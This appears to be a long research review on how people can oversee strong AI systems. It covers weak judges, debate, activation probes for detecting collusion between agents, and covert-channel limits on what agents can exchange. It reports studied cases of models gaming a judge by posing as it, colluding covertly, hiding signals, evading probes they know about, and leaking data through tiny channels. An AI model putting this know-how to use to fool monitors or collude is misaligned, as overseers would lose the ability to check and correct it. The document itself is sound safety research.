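Instructions also matter outside mathematics. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do optimally. The monitors did little better than chance, and their performance had no detectable link with general ability. Several of the leading models were among the worst. Models that had failed scored 99.7% and 100% once they were told what to compare. A weak monitor may therefore have more ability than its results suggest. But to give it the right instructions, someone has to know what kind of flaw to look for, and people won't know that when A is far more capable than they are.

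### When the checked system gets stronger

A monitor that checks A's answers well today could do worse as A improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for other models to spot. So as A improved, it would make fewer mistakes, but B would miss a larger share of them.

*FormalJudge* (2026) found the same for deliberate deception. AI judges became much less accurate as the agents they were judging got larger, and small judges did worst. In the paper's own method, a model only extracts simple facts from the record of the agent's actions, and an ordinary logic program draws the conclusion. This method stayed more accurate than the AI judges, by a margin that grew with the size of the agent. A weak monitor may therefore stay useful across a wider capability gap if people can break its job into small questions of fact. But the model still has to get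 those facts right, and people have to decide which facts would show that something is wrong.

A weak judge is tested hardest when a stronger model learns from its verdicts, because the model can find the judge's blind spots by trial and error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

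At first the model's answers got better, but then they got worse while the judge approved more and more of them. The model had learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems faulty, and write as though it were the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text written as if by the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it faster.

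A smaller study suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than the gap. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics with various judges. Better judges ended up less badly fooled. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of the model it graded was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a larger judge that was only about five times the size of its model. If this held generally, a good judge wouldn't become useless just because A pulled ahead. But Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. The judge was smaller than the model it graded in just one pairing, so the study provides little evidence about weak monitors watching much stronger systems.

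People make poor judges in some of the same ways. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents doing programming work. They ran tests and looked at the results, but missed faults that caused no visible error, because their tests could not have exposed them. They were about as confident when they missed the faults as when they found them.

Arguments from stronger AIs may help people more than they help weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The study was set up so that about half of them started with a mistaken view of the technology. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes,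 weighted by confidence, raised it to 65%. Weaker AI judges improved much less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Borrowing strength from an untrusted critic

Kenton and colleagues also partly remedied the judge's weakness by adding a critic that argued against each answer and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected it. The judge then remained reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. With the weakened judge, letting the model reply to the critic helped further.

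The critic also tried to fool the judge. With no limit on the length of its criticism, the critic won almost every time, because long arguments swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this normally happens unless somebody restricts the players.

A bigger problem for a company worried about collusion is that the critic was the same model as the one it criticised, trained for both roles at once. The judge was weak enough to trust, but it did well only because a strong, untrusted model identified the flaws for it. If that model had not identified the flaws in its own work, the judge would have done no better than it did without a critic. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study have the same problem.

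One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. They in effect told the model and the critic to collude, instructing the model to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. The weakened judge decided between them. Training overcame much of the effect of these instructions, because correct answers won the judge's approval more easily, and the model's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate. But the critic kept inventing faults, and the judge's verdicts were worse.

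Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test. A model that follows an instruction to mislead has no stake in the outcome, so rewards can easily train the behaviour out of it. A model with goals of its own might compete properly throughout its training and collude only when it stood to gain enough. The weak judge would then be unable to tell an honest critic from a colluding one by what it wrote, though examining the critic's internal activity might help.

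## Reading the internal states of agents and monitors

If a critic decides to cover for another AI, the decision presumably leaves some trace in the computation that produces its report. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, and several groups now use their methods to look for collusion. If this works, people could catch a critic protecting another AI even when the critic's report looks honest.

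Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, points out that if two agents share a secure secret code, a monitor that reads only their messages can't detect collusion better than chance. The agents wouldn't need a code if they colluded through a tacit convention.

A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. This works only if models write down their plans. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that this kind of monitoring is fragile under training pressure. A model that loses reward for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out while still carrying out the plan. UK AISI found that unreleased models are becoming harder to monitor,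 which is another reason not to count on readable reasoning from superhuman systems.

### How an activation probe works

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe gives such a list a score.

To train a probe for collusion, researchers run many conversations in which they know who is colluding, and record each agent's activations at the end of its messages. They then fit a logistic regression, a statistical method that finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum, or score, tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and one with −1 and 0.5 would score −0.5. Real probes use thousands of activations.

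A probe is attractive as a check on B because it has no goals and takes no part in the conversation, so it can't make a deal with anyone. It also doesn't need to understand A's code, which a weak monitor struggles to do. If B understands the flaw and decides to hide it, the probe only has to recognise this from B's internal states.

### Combining scores when nobody knows who is colluding

Suppose four agents work together and a probe scores each one. If the overseer wants to know whether any of them are colluding but doesn't know which ones to suspect, she has 11 possible groups of two or more to consider. With 20 agents, she would have more than a million.

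For any one group, she can compute a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the scores if that group were colluding divided by their probability if everyone were honest. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for honest agents and 2 for colluders. Including an agent with score s in the suspected group then multiplies the ratio by e^(2s − 2).

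| Agent | Score | Including it multiplies the ratio by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 20 |
| B | 1.8 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.06 |

The group of A and B has a ratio of about 100, and adding C or D would lower it. One test, the generalised likelihood ratio, uses the highest ratio of any group, which is the 100 here. Another averages the ratios of all 11 groups, which gives about 12. With either test, the overseer raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold that honest agents rarely reach. The 100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was picked as the highest of 11 ratios.

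If the overseer knew in advance which group to suspect and how the scores were distributed, no test would miss fewer cases of collusion than the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case when she lacks that knowledge, and they doubt that one exists. Looking at the highest score works well when one colluder stands out sharply, but combining scores works better when several colluders score slightly above normal. The best test therefore depends on how many agents are colluding and how strongly it shows, which the overseer doesn't know.

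### What probes detected on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a statistical framework called HELIOS and a set of tests for it called NARCBench. They trained probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote between two options, such as which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In the collusive runs, two members had secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. Of 50 such runs, the researchers kept the 36 in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as planned.

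Rose and colleagues then applied the probes, without further training, to two other sets of tasks. One covers six kinds of work, including code review and stock analysis. The other is a blackjack game in which one player hides signals to a partner in ordinary table talk. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tried five ways of turning the agents' activations into a single score for the group.

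| Model | Other kinds of work, worst to best method | Hidden signalling, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method scored 0.99 or 1.00 on hidden signalling for all four models. Language models that read the transcripts did much worse. Claude Sonnet detected 11 of the 20 collusive games, even when given examples from the probes' training data.

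But the best method varied from model to model, and a company would have to choose one before knowing the results. On GPT-OSS-20B, one method detected hidden signalling almost perfectly while another did worse than guessing.

The code review task closely resembles the case of A and B. One agent submits a change with a deliberate security flaw, and its partner writes a review that looks thorough but raises only cosmetic issues. The best method scored 1.00 on this task for the Llama and Qwen models, 0.93 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for GPT-OSS.

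A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of honest runs, the best method for the Llama model caught only 38% of the collusion in the six other kinds of work. That figure is rough because the set has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would make the rate nearly 3%.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

The colluders in NARCBench were following instructions, but Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two reviewers drift into accepting work they can't check. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the other two scored 0.64 and 0.73.

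Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the agents mentioned coordinating when explaining their verdicts in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. The agents may have been hiding something, or there may have been nothing to hide. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgment in these rounds. If many of them involved only poor judgment, the probes' low scores would be less of a failure.

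In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested their own activation probe on the episodes that the original study had released. It scored 0.50, while a simple classifier that counts words in the agents' messages to each other scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2 in 229, since Rose and colleagues generated their own episodes and searched the agents' explanations, rather than their messages, for signs of coordination.

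### Whether probes detect the decision or only the instruction

Every colluder in NARCBench's training data had secret instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instructions rather than the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the instructions but refused to follow them.

They ran 2,500 committee discussions, each with three to eight agents, and 1,476 code reviews. A probe trained with NARCBench's published method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance. They also rebuilt another group's detector, which looks for agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

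Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe by adding refusers and agents that used a private channel for honest purposes to the honest examples. This probe scored 1.00. But the refusers' instructions contained a note saying they had decided not to go along, so the probe might only have learned to detect the note. To test this, they removed the instruction, the note and all private messages from the text, and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The probe's score dropped to 0.61.

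They also trained what they call a decision probe. Every agent got the same instruction and was free to join the scheme or refuse, so the probe had to tell joiners from refusers by something other than their instructions.

| Comparison | What could explain a high score | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | The note, the goal or the decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
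| The same, with the instruction removed | Only what the agents wrote | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free agents who joined or refused | The decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents trained to have a collusive goal, and agents trained to be honest | The goal, the decision or some other trace of the training | 0.995 | 0.93 |

None of these comparisons fully isolates the decision. Removing the instruction leaves the probe with text unlike anything in its training data, which alone could lower its score. The decision probe lost less from the same change, so removing the instruction doesn't destroy everything a probe can use. The free agents are a cleaner comparison, but they weren't randomly assigned to join or refuse, so joiners may have faced more tempting cases.

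The drop was smaller when the researchers repeated the test on another task and two other models. Without the instruction, the probe trained with refusers scored 0.75 on code review, 0.80 on a Mistral model and 0.77 on a larger Qwen model. The instruction therefore explains most of the probe's success, but not all of it. The same probe flagged 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction and 59% of those that received it but did not act on it.

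Probes for deception by a single model have a similar weakness. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detect that a model is working under a deceptive prompt but do not detect whether the deception succeeded.

Mohsin and Rahman found another problem in how people score these detectors. NARCBench's committee runs include the final vote, and colluders count as successful only if they vote for their chosen option. A rule that checks only for such a vote scores 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. The engineer has the same problem if she tests a probe only on cases in which B has already approved A's flaw, because the approval reveals the collusion.

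Much of the probe's advantage over monitors that read text came from its indirect access to the secret instruction, which those monitors couldn't see. In 57% of the committee runs with collusion, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of all attempts, while their probe trained with refusers caught 86%.

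If an outsider slips an instruction to collude into B's input, probing B's internal states might reveal it even though the overseer never sees the instruction. But probing doesn't help much with the main worry, which is that A and B collude without any instruction.

### How useful a decision probe would be

The best version of the decision probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. If one in every 1,000 code reviews were collusive, the probe would catch 45 of the 100 collusive reviews in a set of 100,000. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 4% of its alarms would be real.

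More training examples didn't help much. In one test, increasing the number of joiners in the training data from 160 to 674 raised the share of attempts caught from 10% to 14%. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe is limited by the strength of the signal in a model of this size and by which honest examples it learns from. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

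Evidence can also build up over many reviews. Rose and colleagues describe a method in which the overseer starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by a new likelihood ratio after each review. If the agents are honest and she knows how honest scores behave, the chance that this value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If a colluding pair doubled the value with each collusive review, it would pass 100 after seven such reviews, since 2⁷ = 128.

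The method would work well against two agents that routinely approve each other's bad code. But A and B might collude only once, on the change that matters most, and a single doubling would be far from enough to raise the alarm. The 1% limit also applies only to false alarms, not to missed collusion. Rose and colleagues leave testing the method to future work.

### Goals trained into a model

A superhuman B that colludes would most likely do so because of goals it acquired in training. Mohsin and Rahman came closest to this case by training a model on the replies of agents that had colluded, with the instruction to collude removed. They trained a second copy on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. Although their instructions didn't mention collusion, the trained colluders voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while the honest copies never did.

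The probe trained with refusers told the two kinds of agent apart with a score of 0.995, even though its training data included no agents with a trained-in goal. It still scored 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluders had publicly argued for the wrong option. This is the best evidence so far that a probe could detect a goal that nobody put into words.

At the threshold that had produced 1% false alarms elsewhere, the probe flagged every group with trained colluders, but also 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. Neither probe has yet been shown to work as an alarm. People could reset the thresholds using honest conversations, but they would need to know that those conversations were honest.

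The trained-in goal was also easy to produce and cruder than one a superhuman system might have. The test covered ten scenarios, in which the agents discussed their aim in a private channel and acted on it openly when they voted. The probe may even have reacted to the style of the colluders' replies that the model learned from. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge this possibility, and their honest copies don't rule it out.

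In a further experiment, the researchers removed the pattern the probe detects from instructed colluders' activations while they were writing. Collusion then succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Removing a random pattern made no such difference, and adding the probe's pattern to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the pattern probably represents having an active collusive goal and, to a lesser extent, the decision to act on it. That might be good enough for oversight, since the engineer would want to know that B had such a goal even if B hadn't acted on it yet.

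### Agents that know about the probe

A capable system may well work out that people are reading its activations. Following an earlier test by Das and colleagues (2026), Mohsin and Rahman told their agents that a monitor was reading their internal states. With the threshold unchanged, the monitor caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. When the researchers also told the colluders to try to evade the monitor, it caught 55%.

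Most of the loss occurred because all the scores dropped together. Suppose honest agents score about 1, colluders score about 4, and the threshold is 3. If the warning lowers every score by 2, no colluder sets off the alarm, even though colluders still score about 3 points higher than honest agents. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Das and colleagues saw the same pattern, with little change in AUROC but fewer colluders caught at a fixed threshold. When Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, four of their five methods got slightly worse.

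Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. That is encouraging, but these agents were fairly weak models that had only been told to hide, with no training in hiding and no feedback on whether it was working.

### The cost of using different models

Using different models in a group might make them more independent of each other, but probes may work less well on such a group. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass activations directly to each other instead of writing messages. This is faster than exchanging text, but the activations don't appear in the transcript.

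The detector learns only from normal communication, so it needs no examples of collusion. It checks whether an exchange is unusual, whether it pushed the receiving agent towards harmful behaviour, and whether it contains patterns that rarely occur in normal exchanges. For the second check, the detector compares the agent's choice with what the agent chooses when the exchange is blocked or replaced with a harmless one.

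In a simulated auction where some bidders conspired to keep prices low, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.993 for pairs of the same model and 0.854 for pairs of different models. This means it rated a collusive exchange less suspicious than an honest one 0.7% of the time for same-model pairs and 14.6% of the time for mixed pairs.

Part of that difference may come from the set-up. Different models represent information differently, so Kaur and colleagues had to fit a translator between them, which may have blurred the signal. The collusive signals were also artificial, because the researchers designed them in advance and told the receiving agents to look for a hidden intention. The numbers also include collusion in plain text. The results show that a mixed group can be harder to monitor, but not how much harder it would be in practice.

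Access is a more immediate problem. If the company in the example buys B from another developer, it usually can't see B's activations. The other developer could run a probe and report the result, but the company would have to trust that developer. Even with full access, someone has to train a separate probe for each model, and a method that directly compares activations between agents needs a way to translate between the two models' activations. A company that uses one model in both roles can read it more easily, but copies of one model are also the most likely to collude.

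### Whether this could work on superhuman systems

Detection improved with model size in Rose and colleagues' tests, which is a hopeful sign. Averaged over all the new tasks, the best method scored 0.79 for the smallest model and 0.94 for the largest. Larger models may represent things like deception more clearly. But four models from different families are too few to establish a trend, and size isn't the same as ability. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

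The lack of training examples is a serious obstacle. Nobody has recorded superhuman systems colluding, so any probe for them would have to learn from weaker models or from staged collusion. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe trained on one form could miss another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that probes can also learn shortcuts that stop working after trivial changes to the text. Training on four writing styles improved the probes' performance on new styles, but people can only vary the features they think of.

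Getting the labels right would also become harder. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for. Three people checked 60 of the labels, and their majority judgment matched the model's 97% of the time. This check works when people can follow the discussion. But if B approves a flaw that no person can see, people will label B's review as honest, and the probe will learn to classify such reviews as honest.

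Detectors like Kaur and colleagues' avoid this problem by learning only what is normal, but people still have to decide which communication is normal and which outcomes are harmful. A suspiciously low bid in an auction is easy to define, but a harmful outcome is much harder to define for code that nobody understands. A more capable model may also do a lot of honest work that looks unusual.

People also have to decide what happens after an alarm. At OpenAI, other models investigate it first. If those models collude with the system that set off the alarm, the probe's warning is useless. The company could instead block any change that sets off an alarm and let no AI overrule the block. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that would hold up about one in 100 honest changes, which seems acceptable for critical code. The company would also have to keep AIs from tampering with the probe's software, its training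 data and the activations it receives, which is difficult if AIs write and maintain most of the company's code.

*AGI Ruin* warns of training pressure, which may be the most serious threat. A model that developers penalise for setting off a probe may learn to hide its goal instead of dropping it. Mohsin and Rahman didn't train any agents to beat their probe, but they cite a study by Haralambiev (2026) in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also cites work arguing that probes are trivially easy to evade. Neither result involved superhuman systems, but greater capability would be unlikely to make evasion harder.

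Developers could keep a probe out of training and use it only to decide which models to release, but they would still be selecting for models that pass. Suppose the probe catches 90% of colluding models and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. If 20% of the models a developer trains would collude, about 2.5% of those that pass are colluders. If all of them would collude, the developer needs about ten attempts to get a model that passes, and that model is a colluder.

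## Limiting how much information AIs can exchange

A company that can't rely on reading the internal states of A and B could instead limit what passes between them. If B receives only A's code and A receives only B's verdict, they have little chance to make a deal in words. The limit is built into the connection rather than the models, so it might hold however capable they become. Computer security researchers have studied such limits for more than 50 years, mainly to stop programs from leaking secrets.

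### Lampson's bill

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer can be sure that a program won't leak the confidential data she gives it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells his example. A service program works on the customer's data and then writes a bill. The program's owner gets a copy of the bill but must not learn the data. If the program chooses the exact amount of the bill, it can use that amount to encode information. Suppose the customer wouldn't notice an error of a few cents, so the program can choose any of 16 amounts. The owner can then learn up to four bits of her data, because 16 = 2⁴.

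Lampson called this the confinement problem. In this example, the customer could solve it by working out the bill herself and letting the owner only accept or reject it. But Lampson suspected that closing every such path might be impossible even in moderately complicated systems. For covert channels that people can't remove, he advised reducing the capacity as far as the system's work allows.

Capacity is the most information, in bits per use, that a channel can carry reliably. To calculate it, let X be what the sender tries to convey and Y what the receiver gets. The mutual information between them is

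I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It measures how much Y reveals about X, and capacity is the largest value it can take for any way of choosing X. If X is a coin toss and the receiver always gets it right, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the receiver gets it wrong 10% of the time, it drops to about 0.53 bits. If the receiver does no better than guessing, it is 0.

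Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer (1982) precisely defined what it means for no information to pass from one group of users to another. Under their condition, called noninterference, nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. A and B can't meet this condition because B has to read A's code. The company could still impose it on two reviewers by making sure that nothing either one writes reaches the other.

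Security engineers tolerated slow leaks. The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. They also recommended a way to audit any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. Tolerating slow leaks made sense for large secrets, since a one-megabyte file takes about 93 days to leak at 1 bit per second, but a 256-bit encryption key takes only about four minutes at that rate.

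### From free text to a fixed menu

Ordinary text leaves a lot of room for hidden information. Suppose B writes a 500-token review and can choose between two equally good options for each token. Each choice can carry one bit, so the review can carry up to 500 hidden bits, about as much as 62 characters of plain text. If B must instead choose one of four fixed answers (approve, reject, ask for tests or call a person), it can convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

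The menu makes B much less useful, because B can no longer say where the bugs are. It also doesn't limit what A can tell B. A's program may run to thousands of lines, and A can write it in many ways. The company could run the code through an automatic formatter, which would standardise the layout but leave A free to choose the design.

Reading the messages AIs exchange is no substitute for limiting how much they can exchange. According to Schroeder de Witt, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, two AIs can hold a hidden conversation inside an ordinary one without agreeing on a secret in advance, and no practical audit of the transcript would detect it.

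A monitor can also miss a leak simply because it can't see the private information behind the messages. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads an incident report and tells a second agent which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the second agent doesn't need. The paper describes two versions of the first agent that route every incident correctly and send messages with exactly the same statistical pattern. One version reveals nothing about the private fact, while the other reveals it every time. An auditor can't tell the two versions apart, however many messages it reads, unless it knows which private record lies behind each message.

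They also ran an experiment with a small language model. A dishonest sender revealed the private fact in all 8,192 test rounds and still chose the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. Monitors that checked for unusual structure or wording did no better than chance. A monitor built with exact knowledge of how the sender cheated had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. The engineer would rarely have that knowledge, especially about a system better than she is at inventing ways to cheat.

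### How a single bit can do the damage

Schroeder de Witt argues that when people can't detect hidden messages, a tight limit on capacity often won't keep the damage small. He starts from Lampson's example but assumes that the service program and its owner can both reason strategically and share a good deal of knowledge about the world.

Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits, and she has reduced the covert channel to a single bit. If an ordinary program leaks a bit at random, the chance that it leaks the most damaging one is 1 in 10,000. A strategic program can instead choose the yes-or-no fact that would hurt her most, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. The owner can identify the same fact by considering what lenders care about, so the two don't need to exchange messages to agree on the question, and the single bit only has to carry the answer. Limiting the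 leak to 0.01% of her record therefore may not reduce the harm at all.

A single bit can also coordinate an action. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that a shared signal can help players settle on one of several stable outcomes. In the earlier payoff example, where A and B could settle on either colluding or reporting, one bit that both understood to mean "now" could raise each AI's confidence that the other will collude from 50% to nearly 100%.

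Schroeder de Witt thinks AIs trained from data are especially hard to confine. Nobody can write down everything such a system will do, so people can't certify that it has no covert channels. Training can also produce many conventions that work equally well. The agents settle on one partly by chance, and an outsider who can't repeat the training generally can't predict which.

Schroeder de Witt argues that the danger lies in what the agents choose to keep when they compress information, so the problem goes beyond ordinary data compression, which the older theory of covert channels already allows for. He grants that researchers who measure information leaks already knew that leakage and harm can differ, and had studied attackers who adapt. He claims only that the old limits on leakage, though still valid, no longer imply that the harm is limited once the agents are strategic.

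The problem may be even worse for oversight than Lampson describes. In his scenario, the program's owner never sees the data, so at least one bit has to leak to him. But B sees A's code as part of its job, so a tacit convention between them can work without any hidden message.

Limiting how much information AIs can exchange helps against collusion that requires bargaining or evidence. An AI with 100 billion eight-bit parameters would have to send 800 billion bits to show itself to its partner in full, as programs do in the formal models of cooperation. It couldn't do that by choosing from a menu of four options, which conveys only two bits. But copies of the same model wouldn't need to send anything.

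Limiting how much information the AIs can exchange could also make planted flaws more effective, by preventing A from marking its own flaws so that B can tell them apart from the planted ones. This is difficult because A's code has plenty of room for a mark.

### When a limit on leakage also limits harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for a limit on leakage to limit harm as well:

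- The sender isn't strategic.
- The agents don't share enough conventions for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could convey. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey a fact.

Superhuman systems would be strategic by definition. The company could put a simple program between A and B to forward or rewrite their messages, but A and B would still decide what to say.

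It is also hard to keep the agents from sharing enough conventions to collude. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choice without communicating. He suggests that people should govern what becomes common knowledge among AIs, much as they now govern who has access to what, but admits that it is far from clear what tools could do this. Drexler's advice to restrict communication has a similar aim.

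Reducing capacity is easier to quantify. A yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| How often the fact is true | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

Deliberate flaws would probably be rare, and the rarer they are, the less capacity it takes on average to signal them. If 2% of A's changes contain a deliberate flaw, a hidden channel from A to B would have to carry less than 0.14 bits per change to meet the condition. If only one change in 1,000 does, the limit drops to 0.011 bits. A channel the size of the four-answer menu would far exceed both limits. The condition is much easier to meet if causing the harm requires sending many bits, as stealing a large file does.

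Pandey and colleagues achieved a very low capacity in their routing task by replacing each message with a standard form of the route it named. The receiving agent made exactly the same decisions as before, but the sender could no longer hide anything in its wording. It could signal only through its choice of route, and any departure from the correct route would be a routing error. They proved that if a private fact is equally likely to be true or false whatever the correct route, the leak is at most twice the rate of routing errors. In their test, this limit was 0.028 bits, even if the two agents shared a secret key.

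That is far below the one bit needed to convey a fifty-fifty fact, but about 36 messages could convey the whole bit if each leaked 0.028 bits about a fact that stayed the same. Schroeder de Witt's condition also rules out only reliable communication, and a colluder may need only a better guess. A leak of 0.028 bits could in principle let the receiver guess a fifty-fifty fact correctly up to about 60% of the time.

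This method suits the routing task because each incident has one correct route and people can list all 16 possible routes, whereas nobody can list every correct way to write payment software. Changing the check itself might work better, since in some proof systems each leaked bit can at most double the chance that a false claim gets through.

### Whether greater ability favours the agents

Schroeder de Witt expects confinement to become less effective as AIs improve, even though monitors would improve too. Companies want agents that can plan, reason about other minds, do science and write software, and all these skills also help agents communicate in secret. He thinks the overseer would mostly get better at reading messages, testing agents and narrowing channels. The agents could respond by disguising their messages, checking who they are talking to, and using the remaining channel capacity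 for the most harmful purpose.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had problems with impersonation on their message board and, within days, produced a scheme for signing messages cryptographically. If all the agents had used it, an investigator would have found it much harder to test them by posing as one of them.

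The rest of Schroeder de Witt's case is weaker. He compares what each side's skills are good for but doesn't measure how much either side gains. He also assumes that overseers would use their extra ability mainly to monitor the AIs and reduce how much information they can exchange. Overseers could instead use it to work out which outcomes would do the most damage and make those impossible, which is close to what he recommends.

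The amount of information an AI can send by choosing from a fixed menu also doesn't grow with its ability. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits for any sender, and Schroeder de Witt agrees that limits of this kind hold whether or not the sender is strategic. But a more capable AI can still make better use of the two bits, or find a channel that the designers overlooked.

### Certified limits and their cost

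Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, describes a system meant to limit the information agents can exchange in a way people can check. Before a message reaches another agent, a small program rejects it unless it has a fixed format, every field is in its standard form, it follows correctly from the record of earlier messages, and it comes with a proof that the sender produced it by the agreed rules. Where several answers are equally acceptable, the rules can use a public random number to pick one, so that the sender can't use the choice as a signal.

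Tailor proves an upper limit on what such messages can reveal about a hidden plan. In the simplest case, the permitted content of each message can reveal at most z bits and all other channels together at most r bits. Then n messages can reveal at most

n(z + r) bits.

If agents exchange 20 messages, each carrying at most two bits through a menu choice and 0.1 bits through everything else, the limit is 42 bits in total. Tailor also shows that some leakage is unavoidable if agents keep a free choice, because an agent that may choose among M acceptable answers can convey log₂ M bits, however strictly the program checks the format.

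The proof is only as reliable as the estimate of r, which covers channels such as timing, tool use and changes to a shared environment. People have to make this estimate, and if they overlook a channel, the true leakage can exceed the limit. Tailor also assumes that no message can bypass the checking program, that nobody has tampered with what the program relies on, and that the agents have no physical channel outside the system.

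In strictly controlled tests, a decoder trained to recover the agents' hidden state did no better than guessing. Tailor also scored how useful the agents remained, based on task success, correct format and compliance with the rules. The lowest score was 0.886 in these tests and 0.434 in broader tests with small, openly available models, where leakage varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Decoder's advantage over guessing | Answers exactly right |
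|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 2 points | 92% |
| Group decisions | 4 points | 98% |
| Using tools | 13 points | 60% |
| Planning | 35 points | 67% |
| Negotiation | 35 points | 84% |

Agents leaked most in planning and negotiation, where they can say many acceptable things. Writing software leaves at least as much choice, so A's code would probably be hard to confine in this way.

In Tailor's comparisons, requiring only a fixed format, without any proofs, reduced the decoder's advantage from 31.5 points to zero and raised the average usefulness score from 0.705 to 0.900. Part of the gain in usefulness may come from the score rewarding correct format. The proofs are meant for agents that adapt and look for gaps. Tailor tested the full system against a program that searched for ways to signal, and the decoder's advantage stayed at or below 5 points. But the worst-case estimate of leakage was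 about 2.6 bits, as much as a free choice among six answers would carry.

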